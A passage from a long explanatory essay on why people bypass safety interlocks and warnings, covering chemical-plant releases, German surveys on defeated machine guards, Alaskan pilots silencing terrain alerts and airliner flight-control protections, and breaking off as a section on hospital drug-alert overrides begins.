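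By May 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had put two locks on every reactor's bottom valve, with one key for the cleaning operator and one for the control-room operator. Soviet engineers adopted a similar two-key rule after Chernobyl. But company policy required the control-room operator to stay at his post and hand over his key there. The cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second key would have added protection only if the control-room operator had gone to look at the valve.

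### When an emergency override becomes a tool for ordinary work

Operators at Illiopolis used the emergency hose twice in about 60 days when there was no emergency. Two uses do not prove a habit, and both involved the wrong reactor, so the operators may have thought they were doing something harmless. But a habit could have formed, because the hose worked at once, the supervisor was hard to reach, and using the hose left no trace. If forced violations become routine in the way James Reason describes, there were probably more uses than the two that ended in a release.

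The design also made it easy to mistake the interlock for a fault. From the lower floor, a valve held shut by the interlock looked the same as a jammed valve, because neither would open. An operator who had dealt with sticking valves before could reasonably use the hose to try to fix a jam. A pressure gauge beside the valve switch would have let him tell the two apart without climbing the stairs.

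At Sterigenics, the override was part of ordinary work from the start. The maintenance supervisor needed a password for his job, and the same kind of password let staff skip the step that prevented explosions. Entering it may have seemed no more serious than any other adjustment. Managers could have kept the password for maintenance but made the door interlock depend on a gas reading that no password could override.

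Restricting an emergency override can slow the response to a reaction running out of control, because a locked hose takes longer to use. At Formosa, this delay would have been less serious because the transfer was a last resort after several other measures, and each reactor had relief devices that would open before the pressure burst it. The result of a delayed transfer would probably have been a release of vinyl chloride outdoors, which would have been harmful and which the company would have had to report, but which was less dangerous than emptying a reactor inside the building.

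### Why hours in bypass can mislead

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's reports on Formosa and Sterigenics describe particular bypasses but not how often staff made them. At Formosa, nobody could have calculated this, because using the hose left no record. Engineers who use *layer of protection analysis* to judge whether a plant has enough independent safeguards count only those whose effectiveness can be measured and audited. The Board thought such an analysis would probably have disqualified Formosa's interlock, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable.

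A simple calculation shows how much a bypass can weaken a good safeguard. If an interlock stands bypassed for a share *b* of the time, and fails on a share *f* of the occasions when it is in service and needed, then

share of occasions without protection = *b* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Suppose the interlock fails 1 time in 100 and is bypassed 5% of the time. The plant then lacks protection about 6 times in 100 instead of 1. Making the interlock more reliable would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave the plant unprotected 5 times in 100.

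This calculation assumes that bypasses and dangerous moments occur independently, which they did not at Formosa. If the Board's reconstruction is right, the operator connected the hose because the interlock had just held the valve shut. The interlock might have been in service for all but a few minutes of the year, and looked almost perfect in a log that recorded only hours in bypass, yet still have been off when it was needed. A more useful log would also record how often someone bypassed an interlock just after it had blocked an action.

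## German factories: how often machine guards are defeated

Accident investigations show that bypassing safeguards can be dangerous, but not how common it is, because they rarely cover plants where a bypass didn't lead to an accident. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many safeguards were in use and how many of them had been bypassed.

Collecting more accident reports does not show how often guards are defeated. Between 1996 and 2000, Germany's statutory accident insurers recorded 676,690 non-fatal and 385 fatal accidents at machines. In 62,080 of these, a person operating a machine had reached in or come too close. Some of these people may have defeated a guard, but others may have used a machine that had no guard or had a guard with a gap in it. According to a report on the website of DGUV, the insurers' national association, accident reports did not explicitly mention defeating,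 and the statistics had no code for it. The insurers therefore asked people who work in factories or inspect them.

### Two surveys that counted different things

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, used two questionnaires to study German metalworking firms. They chose questionnaires over a full inspection because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. In 2004, they gave a short questionnaire to the insurers' inspectors and to people attending safety courses. Of the 940 people who completed it, about 65% were inspectors or safety professionals.

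*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that respondents thought, on average, that 14% of protective devices were permanently defeated and another 23% temporarily. These figures are estimates, since DGUV's copy of the questionnaire asks what percentage is defeated "in your opinion". Safety professionals employed by the firms gave a lower total of just under a third.

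The second questionnaire covered 202 defeated safeguards. Inspectors completed it when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. It provides evidence of how and why people defeat safeguards, but not how often, because it excluded safeguards that were working. It probably also missed bypasses that are hard to see, such as software changes.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) describes a later survey of 839 people across many industries. DGUV's research institute, the IFA, ran the survey between 2020 and 2022. It recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, through trade journals and with social media advertisements. Nearly 70% of respondents were safety professionals. Respondents chose to take part, so people with a particular interest in the defeating of safeguards may be over-represented.

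On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. Estimates varied widely between individuals and between industries. The average was 39.6% in wood and metal firms, 22.4% in the chemical industry, and 23.6% in the sector covering energy, textiles, electrical goods and media.

| | 2006 report | 2020–2022 survey |
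|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | Many |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The totals of 37% and 27% measure different things, so they don't establish a fall. Suppose a factory has ten machines with four safeguards each, and workers have defeated one safeguard on each of four machines. They have defeated 10% of the safeguards, but 40% of the machines are affected.

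If every machine has the same number of safeguards, the share of machines with a defeated safeguard is at least as high as the share of safeguards defeated. The 2006 estimate would then mean that at least 37% of metalworking machines were affected, and perhaps many more. The nearest later figure is the 39.6% for wood and metal firms, so defeating could have fallen sharply, stayed about the same or risen slightly.

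When the later survey asked about the trend directly, 57.3% of respondents thought defeating guards had become less common over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common. This is some evidence of a fall, but it relies on respondents' memories, and many of them were judging the results of their own profession's work.

Neither survey measured how long safeguards stayed out of action. A machine counts as temporarily defeated whether its guard is off for ten minutes a month or for half of every shift, so the figures cannot show how much of the time workers lack protection.

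### Jobs that are hard to do with the guard closed

The 2020–2022 respondents could name more than one task for which people most often defeat safeguards. They named fault clearance most often (63.3%), followed by setting up and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). DGUV explains that people doing these jobs usually need to watch the machine move and control its movements precisely. A closed guard can block the view, and opening an interlocked guard stops the machine.

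A typical interlocked door has a metal tongue that enters a switch on the frame when the door closes, which allows the machine to run. A worker who leaves a spare tongue in the switch can run the machine with the door open. The final draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on interlocks, treats spare tongues as readily available, along with coins, tape, string and wire.

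Respondents reported that movable guards, such as these doors, were defeated more often than any other safeguard. In the later survey, 45.4% said people defeated them frequently or permanently. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam. DGUV attributes the lower figure for such devices to people finding them less of a hindrance.

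Lüken and colleagues found that a few machines could not run in certain operating modes unless someone defeated a safeguard. These cases are situational violations, like those of the British railway shunters, and punishing the worker would not make it possible to do the job with the guard closed.

Schedule pressure is also part of the explanation. In the 2004 questionnaire, 22% of the answers about why people defeat safeguards mentioned saving time, 14% mentioned pressure of time or performance, and 7% mentioned higher output. These add up to 43%, but respondents were explaining other people's behaviour as well as their own. A worker may also want to save time just to finish an awkward adjustment, not because a manager has set a tight deadline.

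In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents said that a manufacturer's staff had defeated safeguards while commissioning or servicing a machine at a firm the respondent worked for or supervised. Only 31.1% could say definitely that this had not happened. Respondents most often said it happened during installation, test runs and commissioning. Several said that fitters had explained how to defeat a safeguard, or that the machine had arrived with a spare actuator for operating the safeguard's switch. An employer will find it hard to persuade workers that an interlock matters if the manufacturer's staff have shown them how to defeat it.

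### When managers know

Just over half of the respondents, 50.7%, said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard at their firm or one they supervised. Only 16.9% gave a definite no. DGUV treats this knowledge as tolerance and compares the two groups:

| | Defeating tolerated | Defeating not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
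| Respondents reporting an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The last row gives the share of respondents who knew of at least one accident. DGUV calls this an accident rate, but the survey asked whether an accident had ever happened, so the figures do not show that twice as many accidents occurred where managers tolerated the defeating of guards.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports a statistically significant link between tolerance and accidents. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that tolerance caused the accidents.

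The wording of the question could by itself produce some of the correlation. A manager can know about a defeated guard only if someone has defeated one. In a factory with many defeated guards, a manager is more likely to come across one, and someone is more likely to get hurt, whatever the manager's attitude. An outside safety adviser who supervises 20 firms is also more likely than an employee of one firm to know of both a tolerant manager and an accident. And a manager who knew about a bridged switch may not have tolerated it, but ordered someone to repair it at once.

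Company size could also explain part of the link. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1% in large firms. They were also more likely to say that a manager had known (59.1% compared with 45%). Small firms may have older machines or less help from safety staff, and either could lead workers to defeat more safeguards even if managers disapproved.

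DGUV's breakdown by firm size contains at least one mistake. DGUV reports that everyone who found defeating guards acceptable or tolerable, 18.6% of respondents, came from small firms, but small firms supplied only 14% of all respondents.

Tolerance probably encourages workers to defeat guards, because a worker who sees a supervisor walk past an open guard has good reason to think nobody minds. The survey cannot show how strong this effect is. Researchers could measure it by asking managers at some randomly chosen factories to start enforcing the rules, then comparing the number of defeated guards there with the number at the other factories.

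EUROGIP also reports an estimate that defeating machine guards causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, but does not explain where the number comes from. The insurers' statistics had no code for defeating when the first study began, so the figure needs more support than EUROGIP's news item provides.

### Scoring the incentive before building the machine

In KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), Ralf Apfeld sets out three steps for manufacturers. They should first design the machine so that people have little reason to defeat its safeguards. Next, they should make the safeguards harder to defeat, for example with a coded switch that an ordinary spare part cannot operate. Finally, they should program the controls to detect when a safeguard has been defeated. For instance, if a worker has to open a door to load each part, and the machine has made 50 parts without registering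 an open door, someone has probably defeated the door switch.

This order is sensible because a coded switch does not help a worker who cannot see the cutting tool, and that worker may look for another way round the guard. The IFA has developed a method for finding such problems at the design stage, described in DGUV's *MaSeM*, the page for the method's web version. Someone familiar with the machine lists its operating modes, its safeguards and every task that people do behind each safeguard. For each task, they record what a worker would gain by defeating the safeguard, such as a better view or faster production, and classify the size of the benefit. The software then calculates the incentive to defeat the safeguard.

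According to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a paper in the journal *Safety*, the method has three possible results: the design is acceptable, the manufacturer must improve it, or working without the safeguard may have some benefits. In the last case, the designer should check whether a more practical safeguard is possible. The method cannot predict whether people will defeat the safeguard, because the designer does not know how much stress or supervision there will be in the factory.

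The IFA's method became part of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks. ISO published the current third edition in September 2024, replacing the 2013 edition. Clause 8 covers design to minimise the motivation to defeat interlocks. Annex G gives further information on that motivation, as guidance rather than requirements. *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue entry from the British standards body BSI, lists a European version with an amendment dated 2026.

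Manufacturers also have a legal reason to consider that users may defeat safeguards. The EU's Machinery Directive required manufacturers to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and KANBrief argues that defeating is foreseeable wherever a safeguard obstructs the work. The directive's replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes the health and safety requirements in Annex III mandatory for the design and construction of machinery. It also requires the European Commission to consider foreseeable misuse when assessing the risk of a category of machines. Member states may make their own rules to protect people who install or use machines, as long as these do not allow modifications incompatible with the regulation.

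Legal requirements have not removed the incentive to defeat guards. The Safety paper reports that half of the defeated machines in the 2006 study carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's statement that a machine meets EU requirements.

### One lathe, five safeguards

The Safety paper also describes a test of a related tool for machines already in use. Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal and a Quebec occupational safety institute asked five safety practitioners at four factories to try it. The tool lists 72 possible incentives, including poor visibility, time pressure and a lack of supervision. For each safeguard, the practitioner records whether people already bypass it, picks out the incentives that apply and marks the effect of each as slight or significant. The tool then gives one of four ratings:

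- *High*: people bypass the safeguard, and at least half of the incentives have a significant effect.
- *Significant*: people bypass it, but fewer than half of the incentives have a significant effect.
- *Moderate*: nobody bypasses it, but at least one incentive exists.
- *Low*: there is no foreseeable incentive.

One of the machines was an ordinary lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* gives these results for it:

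| Task | Safeguard | Bypassed? | Incentives | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining | Removable guard against fluid and falling metal | Yes | 12 | Significant |
| Machining | Guard over the chuck, which grips the metal | No | 7 | Moderate |
| Machining | Protective curtain | No | 1 | Moderate |
| Machining | Guard protecting other workers | No | 0 | Low |
| Cleaning | Guard at the back of the machine | No | 1 | Moderate |

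There were 12 incentives to defeat the first guard. Its rating means that at most five had a significant effect, because six would have made the rating High. The incentives included a poor view of the work, time pressure, unusual pieces that did not fit with the guard in place, and tasks for which the lathe had no suitable operating mode.

A factory can use the list to choose a remedy. A transparent guard might solve poor visibility. For adjustments, the researchers recommend special modes in which the machine runs more slowly, perhaps at a quarter of full speed, or moves only while the operator holds down a control. Neither change would relieve the time pressure, which a manager would have to address.

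The ratings are less useful than the list of incentives. The protective curtain on the lathe had one incentive to bypass it, while a light curtain on a press at another factory had 40 during maintenance, yet both were rated Moderate. The researchers partly address this by ranking safeguards with the same rating by number of incentives.

The dividing line between High and Significant has a more serious problem. If people have 10 reasons to bypass a guard and five are significant, the rating is High. If the practitioner then finds two more reasons, both slight, only five of the 12 are significant and the rating drops, even though people now have more reasons to bypass the guard. Counting the significant reasons, rather than calculating their share, would avoid this.

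### What the Quebec test measured

The practitioners applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities, and people bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities. The researchers chose companies that were familiar with the problem, and the practitioners selected machines and activities partly because they knew or suspected that people bypassed the safeguards, so the result can't be used to estimate how common bypassing is in Quebec.

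The most frequent incentives were convenience (18 times) and the need to remove a safeguard because the machine had no suitable mode for the task (17 times). The second incentive agrees with the German finding that people most often defeat safeguards to clear faults and set up machines. At the paper mill, the practitioner recorded only these two incentives for all six jobs behind fixed guards, including adjusting a valve and checking a belt.

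Four companies each answered six yes-or-no questions about the tool. Of the 22 clear answers, 18 were yes, which the researchers reported as 82% satisfaction. One company said the tool was not appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing. All four said its ratings were accurate, but this is weak support, because a safeguard can receive one of the two highest ratings only if the practitioner has already reported that people bypass it.

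The test did not measure whether using the tool reduced bypassing. A factory could find out by counting its defeated guards, changing the machines where workers have the strongest incentives to defeat them, and counting again some months later on unannounced visits. The counts would also show how often guards are defeated based on direct observation, which neither German survey provides.

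## Aviation: pilots who silence warnings or fight automatic protections

Some aircraft equipment records how long its alerts are switched off, which neither German survey measured for guards. In November 2013, a Cessna 208B commuter plane flew into the ground at Saint Mary's, Alaska. Its terrain warning system's memory showed that the alerts had been off for 9,277 of 12,206 operating hours, or 76%. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2017) gives this figure while discussing a later Alaskan crash in which the alerts were also off.

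The figure comes from one aircraft, which investigators examined only because it had crashed, so it can't be used as a rate for Alaska as a whole. It may also understate the loss of protection. Pilots there switched the alerts off mainly to fly low, so the hours without warnings probably included much of the time when the aircraft was closest to the ground.

### A warning set higher than the legal altitude

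A *terrain awareness and warning system* is meant to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into a hillside hidden by cloud or darkness. It compares the aircraft's satellite-derived position and projected flight path with a stored map of the ground. NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) describes one model that gives a spoken caution about a minute before the aircraft would reach hazardous terrain and the command "pull up" about 30 seconds before.

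US rules require turbine-powered commercial planes with six to nine passenger seats to have at least a "Class B" terrain warning system. Under the specification then in force, Class B systems gave alerts when a cruising plane had less than 700 feet (213 metres) of ground clearance. But these planes could legally cruise at 500 feet by day in good visibility. In a set of NTSB slides titled *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, Frantz (2018) attributes the nuisance alerts to this disparity.

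These alerts had a different cause from the false alarms that a rare hazard produces. The equipment measured height correctly, but regulators allowed pilots to fly below its alert threshold. A pilot cruising legally at 600 feet could hear alerts for the whole flight and learn almost nothing from them that a look out of the window would not show.

### Ketchikan, 2015: tours timed to a cruise ship

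On 25 June 2015, a Promech Air floatplane was taking eight cruise passengers back to Ketchikan after a sightseeing trip. The pilot turned west after the first of two nearly identical mountains instead of the second, and the plane hit high ground in poor visibility. All nine people on board died.

Promech had strong reasons to hurry. About 90% of its business was air tours, and if passengers missed their ship, the tour operator had to pay for their accommodation and travel to the next port. That day's passengers were due on board by 12:30, and the ship was to sail at 13:00. The plane took off at 12:07, 22 minutes late. The pilot chose a route over land that took about 25 minutes instead of a safer one, mostly over water, that took about 30. After landing, the passengers still had a bus ride of five to seven minutes. On either route they would have reached the ship after the boarding deadline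 but before it sailed, so the shortcut gained them very little. The pilot's next tour was also due to leave at 12:30.

The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure and the example of more experienced pilots flying ahead had influenced the pilot's choice of route. One Promech pilot said the assistant chief pilot had told new recruits they would have to bend the rules in Alaska. The company's president had led a group of tour flights below 500 feet that morning.

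Investigators confirmed from recorded data, the wreckage and a passenger's photograph that the switch for the terrain alerts was in the "inhibit" position. This setting suppressed the spoken alerts and the red warning flags, but the pilot still had a map display that could colour dangerous terrain. The inhibited alerts resemble the inhibited gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon. Other Promech pilots said they sometimes used the switch because alerts were frequent during tours and water landings. Nobody could establish whether the accident pilot had moved the switch himself or had not checked it.

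The schedule explains the choice of route much better than it explains the silencing of the alerts, which saved no time. The NTSB did not include the silenced alerts in its statement of probable cause. But the plane flew almost straight and level towards the mountain for about 30 seconds, and the pilot pulled up hard only in the last two seconds, so a warning could have helped him if he had heard it early enough and believed it.

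### Togiak, 2016: the same switch without the deadline

Hageland Aviation Flight 3153 left Quinhagak, Alaska, at 11:33 on 2 October 2016 with two pilots and a passenger. It cruised 500 to 700 feet above the ground, then climbed towards mountains and probably entered cloud. At about 11:57 it hit a ridge at an elevation of 2,300 feet, and all three people died.

The evidence that the alerts were off is indirect. The crash damaged the system's memory chip. Investigators found the switch in its normal position but could not rule out that the impact had moved it. In a simulation of the estimated flight path, the system gave alerts for almost the entire cruise. The NTSB reasoned that a crew at a company where pilots routinely silenced these alerts would probably not have listened to them for most of the flight. The crew of another Hageland plane, two minutes behind on a similar route, had silenced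 theirs.

This is convincing for the cruise but less certain for the last minute, because the crew could have switched the alerts back on. In the simulation, the "pull up" warning began 36 seconds before impact, so if the alerts were on, the crew either ignored that warning or responded too late.

Investigators found no evidence that managers or the schedule had pushed the captain to continue. Flying around the worst of the weather would have added less than five minutes. The company's operational control agent had recommended flying under instrument rules, which would have kept the plane high enough to clear the mountains, but then agreed to the captain's preference for visual flight. Another Hageland pilot testified that visual flight was easier on this route because instrument clearances could be slow.

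Promech's pilots worked under heavy commercial pressure. Investigators found no such pressure behind the captain's decision at Hageland, yet pilots at both companies silenced the same kind of alert. The mismatch between 700 and 500 feet therefore explains the habit better than commercial pressure does.

Hageland had no written policy on the switch. The manufacturer said that it was for airports missing from the system's database and that pilots should not use it in normal operations. Managers still let pilots silence the alerts in clear conditions when the pilots could see that they would not hit anything. The company did not specify when to turn the alerts back on, so pilots made up their own rules. One turned them back on during the descent checklist, and another after landing. One pilot thought she might have boarded a plane and found the alerts already off.

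A white lamp stayed lit while the alerts were off, and Hageland's chief pilot said the lamp was very difficult to ignore. The NTSB replied that pilots who used the switch often might come to treat the lamp as another nuisance and stop looking at it. The manufacturer recommended a test before every flight, which would have shown that the alerts were off, but Hageland required one only before the first flight of the day.

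### What the NTSB asked for

In May 2017, after the Promech investigation, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find a way to reduce nuisance alerts while keeping effective terrain warnings for these flights. A new equipment specification that took effect that August lowered the alert height in cruise to 500 feet, but only for new models.

In April 2018, the NTSB also asked the FAA to change the specification so that alerts would not stay off indefinitely if a pilot forgot about them, and to work with operators on procedures for testing, silencing and restoring them. By then, Hageland had added restoring the alerts to its approach and landing checklist.

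The checklist step would probably not have saved Flight 3153, which was still climbing to cross the mountains when it crashed about 10 nautical miles (19 kilometres) from the airport. A time limit might have helped, but a crew that spends most of a 24-minute flight below the alert height may press the switch again each time the alerts return. Lowering the alert height does more because it removes the reason for pressing the switch, but it also gives pilots less margin, and a pilot who cruises at exactly 500 feet will still dip below the threshold.

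### A correct warning dismissed as a database error

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The captain had silenced the terrain warning system after it began giving correct warnings.

Before a 2012 crash near Jakarta, the crew of an SU95 received one "terrain ahead, pull up" warning followed by six "avoid terrain" alerts, all within 18 seconds, according to SKYbrary's *SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012*, which quotes the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. The captain then switched the warning system off because he assumed that its database was wrong. *Sukhoi-Alenia*, an online summary of the accident, puts the first warning 38 seconds before impact.

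asiasingapore's *Pilot error to blame for Mount Salak Sukhoi Superjet 100 crash* (2012), a blog post on the findings, adds that the crew could have avoided the crash by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning. If these figures are right, the captain still had about six seconds to start climbing when he silenced the system.

The investigators also found that the crew did not know the mountains well and that long conversations unrelated to flying had distracted them (Lacagnina, *Circle of Confusion*, Flight Safety Foundation, 2013). The captain had been talking with a potential buyer in the cockpit, according to *Crew Blamed for Superjet Crash in Indonesia* (The Moscow Times, 2012). A sales flight creates pressure because an abrupt climb might look like a fault in the product. This pressure could have made a database error a more attractive explanation, but none of these accounts establishes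 that it did.

Terrain databases can contain errors, so his theory was possible. But he could have climbed first and checked the database afterwards.

### Hard and soft limits on the controls

A terrain warning only alerts the pilot, but many modern airliners also have protections that act on the controls themselves. One important purpose of these protections is to prevent a *stall*, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Small probes on the fuselage measure this angle, called the *angle of attack*.

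In Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces enforce hard limits in normal operation. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* explains that the stick's function changes when the angle of attack passes a set value. Pulling the stick all the way back then gives only the highest angle of attack the computers allow. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, use soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

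The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick fully back and get close to the best climb the wing can give, without taking time to judge where the stall begins. Hard limits also protect a crew that has not noticed the danger. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) covers an Air France A321 that lost speed on its way into Paris in 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection came on, and the aircraft was undamaged.

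Supporters of soft limits reply that no designer can foresee every emergency. To avoid a collision, a pilot may need to bank or pull harder than the limit allows, even at the risk of damaging the aircraft. The computers may also be acting on false readings. In that case, a pilot can overpower a soft limit immediately but must first find a way to turn off a hard one.

Comparing Airbus and Boeing accident rates would not easily settle the question, because the aircraft differ in many other ways. The case for a hard limit is strongest when the sensors are reliable and the pilot is likely to make the mistake it prevents. The case weakens as sensor faults become more likely, unless the crew can quickly remove the limit.

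### Habsheim, 1988: a protection turned off for a display

On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew a new Airbus A320 carrying 136 people low and slowly over an airfield at Habsheim, France, as part of an air show. The aircraft flew into trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died.

The captain wanted to show how slowly the A320 could fly. He planned to disable the protection that automatically applies full engine power when the angle of attack becomes too high, because it would have spoiled the demonstration. The crew meant to pass at 100 feet but descended to about 30 feet with the engines idling. When they called for full power, the engines took several seconds to respond.

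The disabled protection is easy to overemphasize, as is the blocked turbine trip at Chernobyl. The automatic power was designed not to operate below 100 feet on an approach, so it probably would not have come on at 30 feet even if enabled. The hard limit on the angle of attack still worked and kept the aircraft from stalling, but it could not supply the missing engine power. French investigators blamed the low height, the low speed, the idling engines and the late call for power. The captain disputed their findings.

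His decision to disable the protection is still open to criticism. He gave up a safeguard for a display, with passengers on board, and replaced it only with his intention to stay at 100 feet.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen probes against one

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing towards 31,000 feet (9,400 metres) after leaving Bilbao, Spain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the airspeed display and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend, and the crew took about a minute to counter the descent effectively. AINonline's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015) reports that the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute until the crew levelled it off at 27,000 feet. Nobody was hurt.

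Ice had blocked two of the three angle-of-attack probes. The computers compared the three readings and could discard one that disagreed with the others, so two probes frozen at the same angle could cause the computers to discard the correct reading. As an aircraft climbs and its speed approaches the speed of sound, its wing stalls at a smaller angle, so the computers lower the angle at which stall protection activates. Eventually that limit fell below the frozen reading, and the stall protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to stalling.

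The crew could resist with the stick, but Europe's aviation safety agency warned in an emergency directive that this fault could cause a nose-down movement a pilot could not stop even with the stick fully back (EASA, 2014).

A more complete remedy was to switch off some of the *air data reference* units, the computers that process the probe readings. With too few readings to compare, the flight controls change to a simpler mode without the hard limit. Accounts differ on how many units the crew switched off. A summary of BFU (2015) says two, but the passage quoted in SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* mentions only unit 2. The quoted passage is more detailed and probably more reliable. The summary may have confused the crew's action with Airbus's later advice.

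Airbus gave that advice on 8 December, about a month after the incident, telling airlines that crews should respond to this fault by switching off two of the three units. European regulators then required the change in flight manuals. AINonline's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reports that the FAA followed with its own emergency directive. Crews now had an official way to override the hard limit within seconds, if they knew about it.

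### The 737 MAX crashes

The automation on Boeing's 737 MAX could overpower a crew, even though it had no hard limits like Airbus's. A program called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one probe at a time, so a single fault could set it off. Pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switch. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

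On 28 October 2018, a faulty probe triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the crew eventually used two *cutout switches*, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the tail. They adjusted the tail with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight. But their report to the maintenance staff did not mention the cutout switches, and the next crew took off the following morning, as Lion Air 610, with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

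Boeing and the FAA then reminded crews to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with the engines still at take-off power, that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The electric motor later came back on, apparently because the crew had reconnected it to help raise the nose. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

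| Flight | What the crew could do | How long it took | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 1829 | Pull back on the stick, then switch off air data | About a minute to act effectively | Manuals told crews to switch off two of three units |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Use the cutout switches and the hand wheel | Several minutes | Maintenance did not cure the fault |
| Lion Air 610 | Counter each movement, or use the cutout switches | Crashed after about 12 minutes | Boeing and the FAA publicised the cutout switches |
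| Ethiopian 302 | Use the cutout switches, then a wheel too stiff to turn | Crashed after about six minutes | Regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing redesigned MCAS |

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two probes and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. If the first two changes fail, this limit lets the crew keep control without working out what has gone wrong.

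Airbus's "hard" limits and Boeing's "soft" ones differ less than the terms suggest. The Lufthansa crew faced a hard limit and found a way to remove it. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews flew aircraft made by Boeing, which favours giving pilots final authority, but they had to overcome a program that kept repeating its command. A crew's control depends on whether they know what is acting on the aircraft and whether the remedy still works at their speed and height.

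### The pilot's emergency authority

In the US, 14 CFR 91.3(b) lets the pilot in command depart from any of the general flight rules in Part 91 to the extent needed to deal with an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. The rule does not require a second person's approval, unlike the emergency rule for American nuclear plants, which makes sense when a crew may have only seconds to act.

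This authority would not have covered the routine silencing of terrain alerts in Alaska, because there was no emergency. It also would not have helped much against MCAS, because pilots fighting the controls do not usually lack permission to break a rule. The Ethiopian crew were already following the published advice, but the trim wheel was hard to turn.

### What the crew could know

A fair judgement of an override has to ignore how the flight ended. The Superjet captain and the Lufthansa crew both decided a computer was wrong. The Lufthansa crew had evidence from outside the stall protection, since the aircraft was losing height rapidly and the co-pilot had already noticed something odd about the speed display. In the published accounts, the Superjet captain had only his assumption about the database. Outside evidence can mislead, as the water gauge did at Three Mile Island, but it is a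 much better reason for an override than a guess.

The consequences of being wrong also matter. A doubtful warning can still be worth obeying, as with a gas alarm that is rarely true. On the Superjet, an unnecessary climb would have taken a minute or two and caused some embarrassment in front of a customer, while ignoring a true warning killed 45 people. Even if the captain had been 99% sure that the database was wrong, he should have climbed. On the Lufthansa flight, obeying was more dangerous than resisting, because a false nose-down command would eventually have flown the aircraft into the ground, while at 27,000 feet the crew would have had some height to recover from a stall.

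The Lion Air 610 crew are harder to judge. They knew that something kept pushing the nose down, and the cutout switches were part of an existing procedure for a runaway tail motor. But nobody had told them that MCAS existed, and because it started and stopped, it did not look like a motor running continuously. They were also dealing with other warnings. Using the switches would have been justified, but the crew's failure to recognise this in time is better explained by what Boeing had not told them than by poor judgement.

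The Hageland pilots had a good reason to silence the alerts while they could see the ground, because the alert threshold was set too high and their own eyes were a better guide. That reason no longer applied once they lost sight of the ground. The NTSB noted that in this and similar accidents, the aircraft hit the ground after the crew had flown into poor visibility. The second Hageland crew had also silenced their alerts that morning, but they turned away when they saw cloud ahead. The first crew could have known at the time that they should either turn away from cloud or turn the alerts back on.

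## Hospitals: drug alerts and dispensing limits overridden

Hospitals keep better records of bypassed safeguards than the factories in the German surveys. Many doctors now order medicines on a computer, which checks each order against the patient's record. It shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and the computer logs the choice. Researchers can use these logs to calculate the share of alerts that doctors override, without relying on anyone's estimate.

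### How often doctors override alerts

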